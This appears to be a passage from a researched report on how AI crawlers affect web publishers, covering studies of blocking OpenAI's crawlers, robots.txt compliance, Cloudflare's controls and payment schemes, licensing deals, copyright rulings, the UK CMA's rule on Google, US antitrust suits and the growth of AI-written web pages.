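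Like the Wikipedia study, this one uses difference-in-differences, but in a staggered form. The sites blocked AI crawlers at different times, so each could serve as a comparison for those that blocked earlier. For example, if one site blocks in September and another in December, the second site's traffic until December shows roughly what would have happened to the first without a block. If the first site's weekly visits fall from 100,000 to 90,000 in six weeks while the second's fall from 100,000 to 97,000, the estimated effect of blocking is a fall of about 7%. Zhao and Berman averaged many such comparisons, always against sites that had not yet blocked or never did.

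The paper's April 2026 version reports that weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers. It uses only data from before May 2024, when Google launched AI Overviews. The estimate therefore excludes the effect of Overviews, but it describes a period when chatbots sent websites very few readers.

The estimate has shrunk with each revision:

| Version | Fall in all visits | Fall in visits by people |
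|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 23% | 14% |
| February 2026 | 10% | 9%, not statistically significant |
| April 2026 | 7% | Not statistically significant |

All three versions study the same wave of blocking, so the estimate changed because the analysis changed. The February version follows weekly visits for 12 weeks after a block, while the April version follows them for six weeks and uses three separate traffic datasets. Every version found a fall, but the estimate is fragile because it shrank by more than two-thirds over four months of revision. The effect also stops being statistically significant about 20 weeks after blocking.

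The figures for human visits matter more to a publisher's income. The main traffic figures come from Similarweb and may include some bots, and a publisher loses nothing when blocked bots drop out of the count. Zhao and Berman therefore repeated the analysis with data from Comscore, which records the desktop browsing of a panel of American households. In the February version, the margin of error for the change in human visits ran from a 20% fall to a 2% rise. Two other ways of calculating the effect gave falls of 3% and 0.5%. The study has not established that blocking reduced publishers' human readership.

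### Why visits might have fallen

Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots may stop linking to a site that blocks them, or stop mentioning it, so that fewer people think of visiting. Lost links could explain very little of the drop in visits, since chatbots supplied well under 1% of news sites' visits even in 2026. Lost mentions are hard to reconcile with the timing, because visits fell within weeks, while blocking a training crawler affects a chatbot's answers only after the company trains a new model, which takes months.

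Bots disappearing from the count would fit the timing better. But OpenAI's crawlers would have had to make about 7% of the visits Similarweb recorded, which seems too many. All AI companies' bots together made 6.3% of requests on Cloudflare's network in October 2026, after three more years of growth.

Zhao and Berman found no sign that visits fell because publishers already losing readers were more likely to block. In the 24 weeks before blocking, visits to the sites that blocked were changing at about the same rate as visits to the others, and a site's recent growth did not predict when it would block. They also assigned random blocking dates to the sites that had blocked, and repeated this 50 times. None of these sets of dates produced a fall as large as the real one.

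These checks are less useful for ruling out the effects of other things that happened at the same time as the block. A publisher trying to protect its articles from AI companies might also tighten its paywall in the same month. Zhao and Berman compared robots.txt files from before and after the block and found no other important changes, but those files don't show paywall changes. The sample also mixes general news sites with sites such as ESPN, the games site IGN and the celebrity site TMZ, which have different busy seasons. With only 30 sites, a football season or a major news event could affect the average.

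Publishers can reasonably conclude that blocking OpenAI in 2023 did not bring them more readers and may have lost them a few. The study is of little use in deciding whether to block the retrieval crawlers of 2026, which collect pages for assistants that now search the web and cite their sources.

The paper also adds to the evidence that AI Overviews were only one cause of the decline in news traffic. In the six months after August 2024, visits to the 30 news sites fell 13% relative to visits to the 100 biggest retail sites. Most of the fall was in direct visits, while visits from Google held steady around August. The size of the gap is uncertain because those months included the Christmas shopping season, when retailers gain visitors.

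After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, news pages also gained about 50% more advertising and tracking components compared with retailers' pages. Extra advertisements can raise income per page view, so they may have offset part of the income lost from fewer visits.

### Which crawlers obey robots.txt

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) tested how well crawlers obeyed robots.txt on a Duke University website in early 2025. The site used four versions of the file for two weeks each. The first allowed almost everything, and the second asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages. The third told most crawlers to stay out of all but one section of the site, and the fourth told them to stay out of the whole site. Both of these exempted eight crawlers, including Googlebot and Bingbot.

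The table shows the share of each crawler's requests that followed the rules. When the rules closed the whole site, a crawler could score 100% only by requesting nothing except robots.txt.

| Crawler | Operator | Promises to obey? | One section open | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| AhrefsBot | Ahrefs | Yes | 100% | 100% |
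| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0% | 3% |
| Headless Chrome | Anyone | Unknown | 28% | 1% |

The training crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic obeyed a complete ban. GPTBot scored poorly on the partial ban, but it may have been using an old copy of robots.txt. The partial ban came first, so a crawler that seldom checks for changes would have missed it. Kim and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of the AI assistants and AI search crawlers they observed checked robots.txt at least once a week.

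Applebot's score is probably misleading. According to Apple's documentation, Applebot follows a robots.txt file's instructions for Googlebot if the file has none for Applebot. The test file allowed Googlebot, so Applebot may have been following Apple's documented policy when it broke the file's rule for unnamed crawlers.

Impostors using these crawlers' names may have caused some of the other failures. Many scrapers use headless Chrome, which is the ordinary Chrome browser run by a program without a window, and they almost entirely ignored the ban. The experiment covered one site, and some crawlers visited it only a few times, so small differences between scores mean little. But the broad pattern is a problem for publishers, because robots.txt works best on companies that identify themselves and have made public promises, and hardly works at all on anonymous scrapers.

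### How many sites block AI crawlers

News publishers block AI crawlers far more often than other sites do. Fletcher (2024), cited by Zhao and Berman, found that 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. In Zhao and Berman's own data, which run to 2025, the blocking rate was a little under 60% for the 500 biggest news publishers and under 10% for the biggest retailers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of misinformation sites.

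*Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 17% of sites on Cloudflare's network block AI training and fewer than 1% block search. Mehri and colleagues read the robots.txt files of 569 software start-ups in October 2026 and found that only 3.2% blocked a training crawler and 0.5% blocked an AI search crawler.

Whether a site wants to block AI crawlers depends on what it sells. A publisher sells the article itself, or the reader's attention to the advertisements around it. Cloudflare's *Say it once* suggests that a furniture shop, by contrast, may want AI companies to train on all its pages so that chatbots recommend its products.

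A minority of sites can remove a lot of good text from AI training data by blocking crawlers. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes an audit by Longpre and colleagues of 14,000 sites whose pages appear in three large collections of training data. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text in those collections that robots.txt files restricted for AI crawlers rose from almost none to more than 5%. For text from the best-maintained sites, it rose to more than a quarter. Many sites' terms of service contradicted their robots.txt files, so even a careful AI company could not always tell what the owner wanted.

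### Cloudflare's controls from July 2025 to September 2026

Cloudflare can block a crawler before its request reaches the publisher's server, so a site on its network does not have to rely on the crawler's cooperation. On 1 July 2025, it began blocking AI crawlers by default on websites new to its network. It also opened a private test of Pay Per Crawl, which lets a site admit each AI crawler free, charge it or block it. Roger Lynch, the head of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, called the plan "a game-changer for publishers" in Cloudflare's announcement.

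A year later, Cloudflare stopped treating all AI bots alike. Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* divides them into search bots, agents and training bots. Search bots include crawlers that build indexes for AI assistants. Cloudflare says site owners should expect visits or other fair compensation from all search bots. Agents include bots that fetch pages in response to a user's request and AI systems that operate a web browser for someone.

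Cloudflare planned to block agents and training bots by default from 15 September 2026 on pages with advertising, while still admitting search bots. Lee and Becker reason that an advertisement shows the owner wanted a person to see the page. The plan covered new websites, and Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* reports that it also covered existing free accounts whose owners did not opt out.

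Cloudflare said that when a crawler had several purposes, it would apply the strictest rule for any of them to the whole crawler. Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot collect pages for both search and training, so a site that blocked training would also have blocked all three. Publishers that wanted only to keep their articles out of AI models could have disappeared from Google.

Cloudflare changed course before the deadline. In August it introduced Bot Preference Sync, which writes a site's robots.txt from the choices its owner makes in Cloudflare's dashboard. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*, reports that sites funded by advertising now disallow training by default. On 15 September, Cloudflare dropped the automatic block on Googlebot and gave owners four settings for training crawlers:

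| Setting | Crawlers used only for training | Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Admitted | Admitted |
| Disallow AI Training | Blocked | Admitted, with a request in robots.txt not to train |
| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages |
| Block | Blocked | Blocked |

Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents the second setting as a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. For those three companies, the setting is again only a request, because they still receive the page and the site must trust them to use it as asked. Southern (2026) notes in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Google and Apple already honor training opt-outs, while Microsoft's support for the robots.txt rule is still to come. The setting also doesn't affect AI Overviews, which Google generates from its search index.

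### How a crawler identifies itself and pays

A website's owner can charge for crawling only if they can identify the crawler's operator. User-agent strings are too easy to fake, so Cloudflare and others support Web Bot Auth, a method of signing requests. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, adopted it as a working document in September 2026. The crawler's operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key on its own website. The crawler signs each request with the secret key, and the site it visits checks the signature against the public key. An impostor without the secret key can't produce a valid signature.

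In Pay Per Crawl, the exchange then runs as follows:

1. The crawler asks for a page.
2. If the page has a price and the crawler has not offered to pay, Cloudflare replies with the status code 402, "Payment Required", and states the price.
3. The crawler gives up or repeats the request with a line accepting the price. It can save a step by naming the most it will pay in its first request.
4. Cloudflare delivers the page, records the charge, bills the crawler's operator and passes the money to the publisher.

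A low price per page would bring in little. In Chowdhury's sample price list, a request for training costs 0.2 cents, or $2 for 1,000 pages. The gardening magazine earns $15 from 1,000 page views by people. If it had lost half of its $675, it would need 168,750 paid requests to replace that income. In the earlier example, even Google fetched only 120,000 of its pages. The magazine could raise its price, but if its article on lawn weeds is too expensive, an AI company can usually find another one elsewhere.

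Charging per page also doesn't reflect how useful a page is. An AI company may fetch an article once and use it in thousands of answers, or fetch it every day and never use it. In July 2026, Cloudflare began to replace Pay Per Crawl with Pay Per Use, which pays a publisher when its content appears in an answer. Chowdhury reports that Cloudflare calls this an experiment and is running it with Ceramic.ai and You.com, two companies far smaller than OpenAI or Google. Publishers earn more from useful articles under the new method, but they have to trust a count of answers that only the AI company can see in full.

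All these charges depend on a company that operates between the crawler and the site. Chowdhury, an independent researcher, proposes an alternative called terms.txt. The site's owner lists a price or a refusal for each section of the site and each purpose, and the owner's server enforces the list. His prototype added less than a thousandth of a second to each request. Terms.txt would also give the crawler and the site a signed receipt for each page, which could support payment per crawl or per use.

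He acknowledges that such a system can check who sent a request and whether they paid, but can't force an anonymous scraper to sign anything or check what happens to a page after delivery. If a company pays the price for search and then trains a model on the page, the publisher would have to find out and enforce the contract.

### The RSL standard

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) gives websites a common way to state their licensing terms. A group that included Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and People Inc. launched it in September 2025. A publisher adds a line to robots.txt that points to a machine-readable licence file. The licence can be free, or it can require credit or a subscription. It can also set a fee for each crawl or for each answer that uses the page. Version 1.0, published that December, lets a site allow ordinary search results while refusing to supply AI answers.

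RSL also has a collective that negotiates for its members, much as music-royalty societies do for songwriters. This could help the gardening magazine, which is too small for an AI company to negotiate with directly. But no major AI company had agreed to pay under RSL when it launched. Crawlers can also ignore a licence file as easily as the rest of robots.txt, so publishers still need their own barrier or a network such as Cloudflare, Akamai or Fastly to enforce the licence.

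The IETF is working on a standard vocabulary for similar preferences. Its working group is not allowed to address enforcement, so the standard will make requests clearer but not binding.

### What AI companies have paid

Cloudflare has published little evidence that charging crawlers brings in money. When Lee and Becker marked the first anniversary of Pay Per Crawl, they gave no figure for payments to publishers. Most of the known money comes from private licence deals with large companies. The sums below come from press reports and company accounts, and the last column is a rough calculation:

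| Publisher | Buyer | Reported value | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | About $250 million over five years, partly in credits | 0.5% |
| The New York Times | Amazon | $20–25 million a year | 0.8–1% |
| Dotdash Meredith (now People Inc.) | OpenAI | At least $16 million a year | 0.9% |
| Chegg | Undisclosed | $10.8 million in 2025 | 2.9% |

For the three news and magazine publishers, each deal is worth 1% of revenue or less. A large news site that gets 30% of its visits from search and loses 16% of those to AI Overviews loses about 5% of its total visits. If its income fell by the same proportion, it would need about five such deals to cover the loss. However, a licence costs almost nothing to fulfil, so most of the money is profit.

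OpenAI's agreement with News Corp and Amazon's with The New York Times both cover AI training and the display of news in AI products. A fixed fee protects the publisher if few people see its work, but it doesn't rise if the assistant becomes more popular. Perplexity chose to share revenue instead, and in August 2025 set aside $42.5 million for publishers. People Inc. later agreed to a pay-per-use deal with Microsoft, so its income from the deal depends on how often Microsoft's AI products use its articles.

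Blocking can help publishers in such negotiations, because a company has less reason to pay for pages it can fetch for free. Zhao and Berman suggest that some publishers accept a short-term loss of visits for this reason. Some sites in their sample stopped blocking in 2024, when OpenAI was signing many of its news deals, though Zhao and Berman do not link the two. Lee and Payne suggest that publishers use Cloudflare's records of each company's crawling as evidence in licence talks.

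### Copyright rulings on AI training

The first American rulings on AI training gave publishers some leverage, but less than they had hoped for. In February 2025, a federal court in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to train a competing research tool. That June, two judges in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books in training, and so did not need permission. Judge William Alsup held that fair use did not excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had too little evidence, but said that writers might win other cases by showing that AI-written work was flooding their market. Both judges refused to count lost fees for training licences as harm, which weakens the case of any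 publisher that asks to be paid for training alone. A publisher has a stronger case if the AI company obtained its articles unlawfully, or if it can show that the company's answers compete with them. These were trial-court decisions, and appeals could change the law.

### Publishers without a deal

Licensing deals favor publishers with large archives, famous names and lawyers. An AI company that wants reliable news can sign a few dozen contracts and cover most major events. If it signed separate contracts with a hundred thousand small sites, each contract would often cost more to negotiate than the site could earn from it. Google's pilot includes about 400 publishers, many more than most AI companies have signed but a tiny fraction of the sites Googlebot crawls.

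The gardening magazine has little to bargain with, because AI companies can easily replace its advice on weeds. It can join a collective or set a price through Cloudflare, but it can't make anyone buy. Its best customer would be Google, which takes more from it than any other company, but the magazine can't block Googlebot without losing search traffic it needs.

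## The British rule on publisher content and the American antitrust suits

Publishers have complained to regulators and courts in several countries that they had to let Google use their pages in AI answers or give up ordinary search traffic. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) largely accepted this complaint and in June 2026 ordered Google to let publishers refuse this use of their pages. In the United States, a federal judge that year dismissed three suits based on similar complaints. The European Commission is still investigating.

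### The choice before June 2026

Publishers could use the nosnippet tag to keep their text out of AI Overviews, but the tag also removed the extracts under their ordinary links. The January consultation version of the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) cites a 2019 Google study in which sites lost 45% of their traffic when Google shortened their listings in roughly this way. Google published that figure while campaigning against a European copyright law, so it had a reason to stress how much snippets help publishers.

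Suppose an Overview has already cut the gardening magazine's visits from 30,000 to 16,000. If the magazine then used nosnippet and lost 45% of the remaining visits, it would have 8,800.

The CMA also collected data from 13 news and press publishers. Google Search and Google's Discover feed of suggested articles together supplied 37% of their online referrals, more than all other outside sources combined.

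According to the CMA, Google has run its own randomised test of AI Overviews. On searches that would trigger an Overview, people clicked through to publishers' sites less often when Google showed it. The CMA removed the size of the fall from the published document, so the test supports Agarwal and Sen's finding that clicks fall but can't be used to check their figure of about 40%.

### The legal basis

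The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA write rules for a company with "strategic market status", meaning entrenched market power and a strategically significant position in a digital activity. The CMA gave Google this status in general search on 10 October 2025. The CMA did not have to show that Google had broken any law, and it says the status does not imply that Google did.

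Each rule must be proportionate and serve at least one of three aims in the Act. The CMA based this rule on two of them, fair dealing and "trust and transparency". The Act also lets the CMA impose rules that stop a company from requiring or encouraging people to use its other products alongside the one it dominates, a practice that closely matches the publishers' complaint.

### What Google must do

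The final version of the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), dated 3 June, covers anyone in any country who puts content on the web. It applies only to AI answers that Google shows to people in the UK. The CMA included foreign publishers partly so that British sites that opt out would not lose traffic to foreign rivals that could not opt out.

| Subject | Google's duty | Limits |
|---|---|---|
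| AI answers in Search | Let sites withhold content by folder and by page | No separate choice for AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| Training | Let sites withhold content from its AI models, inside and outside Search | No removal of text already in a model |
| Ranking | Not penalise sites that opt out | Indirect effects on ranking may remain |
| Data | Report impressions, clicks and click-through rates for AI features | One combined figure for all AI features |
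| Attribution | Take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, with a way to reach them | No fixed number or position of links |

The training duty covers fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a particular task. Opting out affects only future training, because the CMA did not require Google to remove text from existing models.

Google is also not allowed to get around an opt-out by, for example, paying someone else to crawl the site. But the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* allow Google to use open-source datasets whose content was obtained legally. Several publishers objected, and the CMA replied that anyone can use such datasets. A publisher that wants to keep its content from reaching Google this way would also have to block the crawlers that collect content for the datasets.

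Most of the duties came into force on 3 December 2026, six months after the decision. Google has until 3 March 2027, nine months after the decision, to offer control over individual pages. The CMA's *Publisher CR Notice* keeps the rule in force until October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it.

A second rule, described in the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), followed on 17 June. It requires Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI features. If at least 50 publishers send Google feedback about a major ranking change within 30 business days, Google must pass the details to the CMA, according to the CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice*. Sites that Google has manually removed from its index also get a way to dispute the removal.

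### Google's objections and the changes after consultation

The January draft did not cover fine-tuning of the models behind Google's search answers. Publishers warned that Google could use their articles for fine-tuning even after they opted out of appearing in the answers. Google replied that fine-tuning teaches a model how to process information and doesn't create a substitute for anyone's website. It added that the same models help rank ordinary results, so excluding a site's pages might make Google rank them less accurately.

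The CMA added fine-tuning anyway. Google later told the CMA that it could keep withheld pages out of the models used only for AI answers, and that it didn't expect to need an additional control. This makes Google's warnings about cost less convincing.

Google also argued that letting publishers opt out page by page would force it to crawl sites constantly. The CMA saw no evidence of this and pointed out that Google already offers similar page-by-page choices for other purposes. It moved the page-by-page requirement from the guidance into the rule, but gave Google the extra three months. The CMA also strengthened the ban on retaliation, in case Google demoted a site in other countries for opting out in Britain.

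Google won some concessions. The CMA dropped a plan to make it publish accuracy measures for its AI answers, because its competitors would not have had to do the same. The CMA also dropped guidance about crediting every source that made a "significant contribution" to an answer, after Google said it might have to show dozens of irrelevant links. Many publishers had asked for separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, but the CMA did not require them after Google said the two were merging. Publishers will find it hard to tell whether one feature sends them readers and the other doesn't. But Google must let publishers identify visits from AI features, so they can check whether those visitors stay longer or buy more, as Google has suggested.

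Many publishers wanted the CMA to go further and require separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block one and allow the other. The CMA thought this would work about as well as better controls but cost more. Google put the cost at over £150 million a year, though it had little confidence in the estimate. As a rough check, the CMA scaled up Common Crawl's electricity use and estimated that Google's electricity alone would cost £30–45 million a year. Publishers replied that Google already runs several crawlers, but those do far less crawling than Googlebot. Even with separate crawlers, publishers would still have to trust Google not to pass copies from one system to another.

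### What Google has released

Google began testing its opt-out switch in Search Console in June and has shown site owners their clicks from AI features since 1 December. In August, the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026) said that Google was already rolling out parts of the control. The British rule requires an opt-out only for answers shown in the UK, but Google may choose to apply it more widely.

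The CMA's August summary gives no figures on how many sites have opted out. Google must include usage data in its compliance reports, which are due every six months in the first year. One hint is that sites opted out through an older control, Google-Extended, less often than they blocked similar crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot, according to a Google document cited by the CMA. A few publishers told the CMA they had not used Google-Extended partly because they weren't sure how it worked. Clearer information may therefore increase use of the new switch, but publishers also have to consider what their competitors will do.

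### Why one publisher may lose by opting out alone

Suppose the gardening magazine and one rival have equally good articles on lawn weeds, and nobody else has written about the subject. People search for it 100,000 times. Without an Overview, each site gets 30,000 visits. With an Overview, each gets 16,000 visits from its ordinary link, and the links inside the Overview bring another 3,000 in total, divided between the sites it cites. These figures are close to the rates in Agarwal and Sen's experiment.

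If either site stays in, Google can still write the Overview from that site's article. It disappears only if both opt out. Each cell gives the magazine's visits first:

| | Rival stays in | Rival opts out |
|---|---|---|
| Magazine stays in | 17,500 / 17,500 | 19,000 / 16,000 |
| Magazine opts out | 16,000 / 19,000 | 30,000 / 30,000 |

If the rival stays in, the magazine loses 1,500 visits to it by opting out. If the rival opts out, the magazine gains 11,000 visits by opting out too. Both sites would be much better off if both opted out, but neither wants to be the only one to do so.

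With a single rival, the magazine might reasonably risk opting out. The possible gain is so much larger than the possible loss that the magazine would benefit, on average, if the rival had more than a 12% chance of opting out too. But many sites have advice on lawn weeds. If the magazine had ten rivals and each had an even chance of opting out, the chance that all ten would do so is only about one in a thousand. In practice, by opting out the magazine would almost certainly give up its links in the Overview and get nothing in return.

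The loss could also be larger than 1,500 visits. The site that opted out as a test had been getting an estimated 21% of its clicks from Google's AI features. AI Mode replaces the usual list of results with a generated answer, so a site that opts out may have no other link on the page. The CMA acknowledged that opting out might still harm publishers, and that the harm could grow if AI features become more central to search. It also noted that Google can probably replace much of the content that publishers withdraw, because its index is so large.

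A publisher with unique content can gain visits by opting out, whatever its rivals do. If the magazine had spent five years testing weedkillers and nobody else had comparable results, Google couldn't answer questions about those tests from a rival's page. The right-hand column of the table would then apply, and the magazine would gain 11,000 visits by opting out. An exclusive investigation or original data could give a newspaper the same advantage.

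The advantage may not last, because copyright doesn't protect facts. A rival can report the test results in its own words, and Google can then summarise the rival's article. The magazine would do best to withhold the test results but not its ordinary gardening advice. Until page-level control is available, it may have to do this by putting the results in a separate folder.

### A right to refuse, but no price

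The rule doesn't require Google to pay anyone. The CMA expects the opt-out to help publishers negotiate, because Google may have to offer them something to keep them from opting out. The rule lets Google make such deals, and Google's licensing pilot shows that it will pay some publishers. But this is little help to the gardening magazine, because Google can easily replace its advice on weeds.

Some publishers made this point during the consultation and asked the CMA to work on payment terms sooner. Two respondents, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, cited the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, which gave press publishers the right to refuse the use of their work or charge for it. They argued that Google's greater bargaining power had undermined that right. KGI (2026), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, also criticised the CMA's proposals for not addressing the causes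 of Google's market power.

The CMA still thinks the opt-out will reduce the imbalance. It has promised to monitor whether publishers obtain fair payment, and to bring forward work on a "fair exchange of value" if they need more help. The opt-out could give a publisher with unique articles considerable leverage in negotiations. Most small sites probably won't earn any money from it unless many of them use it together.

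### The Arkansas and Mississippi publishers

The American suits all came before Judge Amit Mehta in Washington. In 2024, in a case brought by the US government, he had ruled that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The publishers still had to show that Google had harmed them in a way that antitrust law covers.

Helena World Chronicle, a newspaper publisher in Arkansas, and Emmerich Newspapers of Mississippi sued Google, saying they had lost customers and licence fees. *US judge dismisses Google monopoly claim brought by local publishers* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Mehta dismissed their case in March 2026. He noted that the companies had suffered these losses as news publishers, not as search engines, and held that they had no standing to sue over Google's conduct in the search market.

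The companies also claimed that Google had a 66% share of online news. They based this on all visits to 215 leading sites and counted every visit to Google, YouTube or Gemini as a visit for news, even if the person was looking for a plumber. Mehta called the inference "utterly fanciful". The figures also left out news apps.

The publishers mainly argued that Google had engaged in tying, in which a company with power over one product refuses to sell it unless the buyer also takes a second product. For example, a printer maker might sell printers only to customers who also buy its ink, taking business from other ink makers. The publishers said that Google gave them search traffic only if they let it republish their news and train AI on it.

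Mehta thought this was the wrong description, because Google was making the publishers supply something, not buy another product. He called the arrangement "a sale of one product conditioned on the reciprocal supply of another" and said it was not tying, "coercive or not". He also accepted Google's argument that Search and AI Overviews are not the separate products that a tying claim requires.

### Penske and Chegg

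Chegg and Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, also accused Google of reciprocal dealing, in which a company does business with another only if it gets business in return. This fits the exchange of pages for search traffic better than tying does.

Mehta dismissed both suits on 30 September 2026, concluding that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). The reciprocal dealing claims required the companies to show an agreement with Google, but Rao (2026), in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*, reports that Mehta found only an "expectation". The lack of a contract between publishers and search engines now counted against the publishers. They could reply that they have no more choice under an unwritten condition than under a written one.

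*グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* (久遠, 2026) reports that the tying claims failed because the companies had not shown that there were two separate products. Mehta also found that they had defined the relevant market too vaguely to support a claim of attempted monopolisation. He did not consider their state-law claims, which they may be able to bring again in state courts. An appeals court could disagree with him about what counts as an agreement or a separate product.

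None of these rulings depended on whether AI Overviews reduce traffic, so the suits would have failed even with better evidence of lost clicks. The American publishers had to show that Google's conduct fit an existing category of violation, while the CMA only had to show that Google was powerful enough to need rules and that this rule was proportionate. But a successful American suit could have brought the publishers damages, whereas the British rule gives publishers nothing for past losses.

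### The European Commission's inquiry

*The tiger awakes*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the British rule goes further than the Digital Markets Act, the EU's main law on large technology platforms. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of online content for AI under ordinary competition law rather than the Act, so it has to decide whether Google abused a dominant position.

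The Commission has also been examining Google's opt-out. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, reports that the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about the opt-out, with answers due by 28 August. The answers could influence whether the Commission accepts it as a sufficient remedy.

Google launched AI Overviews in France on 22 July 2026, and within three weeks a French press association had complained to the national competition authority. *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the association wants the authority to go beyond an opt-out and force Google to pay for the content its Overviews use. The CMA has not required such payment.

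At the end of October, while the Commission's investigation was still open, five French publisher groups gave it evidence from the French launch (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). If the Commission finds that Google broke the law, it can fine the company up to 10% of its global annual revenue.

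## What search indexes contain now: machine-written pages and missing sites

AI scraping may be changing what search indexes contain, as well as how search engines use that content. Scrapers can use a model to reword other people's articles, then publish the results, and site owners who object to scraping may block search crawlers along with AI crawlers. An index could then hold more junk and fewer of the pages people want.

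### Four measures of an index

Researchers can measure at least four things about an index:

- Coverage is the share of worthwhile public pages that the index contains.
- Freshness is how soon the index picks up new and changed pages.
- Originality is the share of its pages that nobody copied or reworded from another site.
- Relevance is the share of the top results that answer the searcher's question.

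*A Framework for Evaluating the Retrieval Effectiveness of Search Engines* (2015) treats coverage and freshness as properties of the index and tests the quality of results separately. The quality of an index can differ widely from the quality of the results searchers see. If 900 of an index's 1,000 pages on lawn weeds are worthless but the engine ranks the other 100 first, searchers see ten good results. Another index might hold only ten worthless pages, but if the engine ranks them at the top, they fill the first ten results.

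Ranking can also make the problem worse. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) searched a pool of pages, 67% of which were written by AI, and found that AI-written pages made up more than 80% of the results. Originality fell, but the answers that an AI system drew from those results stayed about as accurate as before. The AI pages in that test were competent marketing articles. When Yu and colleagues added deliberately harmful pages instead, a standard method that ranks pages by their words let through about 19% of the harmful content, while rankers built on language models blocked more of it.

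### Product reviews in 2022 and 2023

The best-known test of whether the quality of search results has declined covers a period when few websites used language models. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) collected the top 20 results for 7,392 product searches, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They ran the searches first in August 2022, then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023.

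The researchers looked for affiliate links, which earn a site a commission when a reader clicks through to a shop and buys something. They also classified by hand the sites that appeared most often. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research engine that ranks pages by their words.

| | Google (via Startpage) | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result pages with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
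| Frequent sites classed as spam | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |
| Frequent sites classed as review farms | 16% | 15% | 15% | 10% |

Only 2.35% of pages in a large sample of the web had affiliate links. Higher-ranked results had more of these links on average, and their wording was more repetitive. The search engine ChatNoir returned less spam, partly because marketers don't optimize pages for it. It also found fewer reviews of any kind, so its results weren't necessarily more useful.

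Some of the spam came from scraping. Bevendorff and colleagues saw sites that started as seemingly legitimate review pages and later switched to publishing scraped or embedded Amazon search results. These sites usually disappeared quickly, especially after Google changed its ranking.

Google's updates reduced the number of affiliate links in its results, but affiliate pages slowly returned between updates. Over the year, Google's results improved somewhat on this measure, and Bing's, which started out worse, improved more. Text quality, measured by the variety of words on a page, fell slightly at all three engines. The study shows that commercial spam was a persistent problem for product searches, which attract more of it than searches on most other subjects. It doesn't show that Google as a whole was getting worse, or that AI was responsible.

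Averages can also hide bad results for unusual searches. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) found that three general ranking updates and two spam updates had no large effect on the average quality of the sites Google listed. But Google had at some point shown a low-quality warning on its results for 375 of the searches (0.03%). By the third round of data collection, those warnings had gone, but many of the results were still poor.

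### How much of the web AI has written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages that Common Crawl collected between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that about 24% of pages in the latest collection contain text that AI wrote or edited. The share was close to zero before 2022, and since January 2025 it has grown by about 8 percentage points a year.

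The estimate depends on software that detects AI text, which makes two kinds of error. It flags some human writing (false positives) and misses some AI writing (false negatives). If researchers know both rates, they can correct for them:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate)

Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this correction. They treat every flag on a page from before 2022 as a false positive, and by that measure their main detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. In tests on text known to be AI-written, it missed about 28% of the English text and 64% of the other text. The estimates for other languages are therefore much less reliable.

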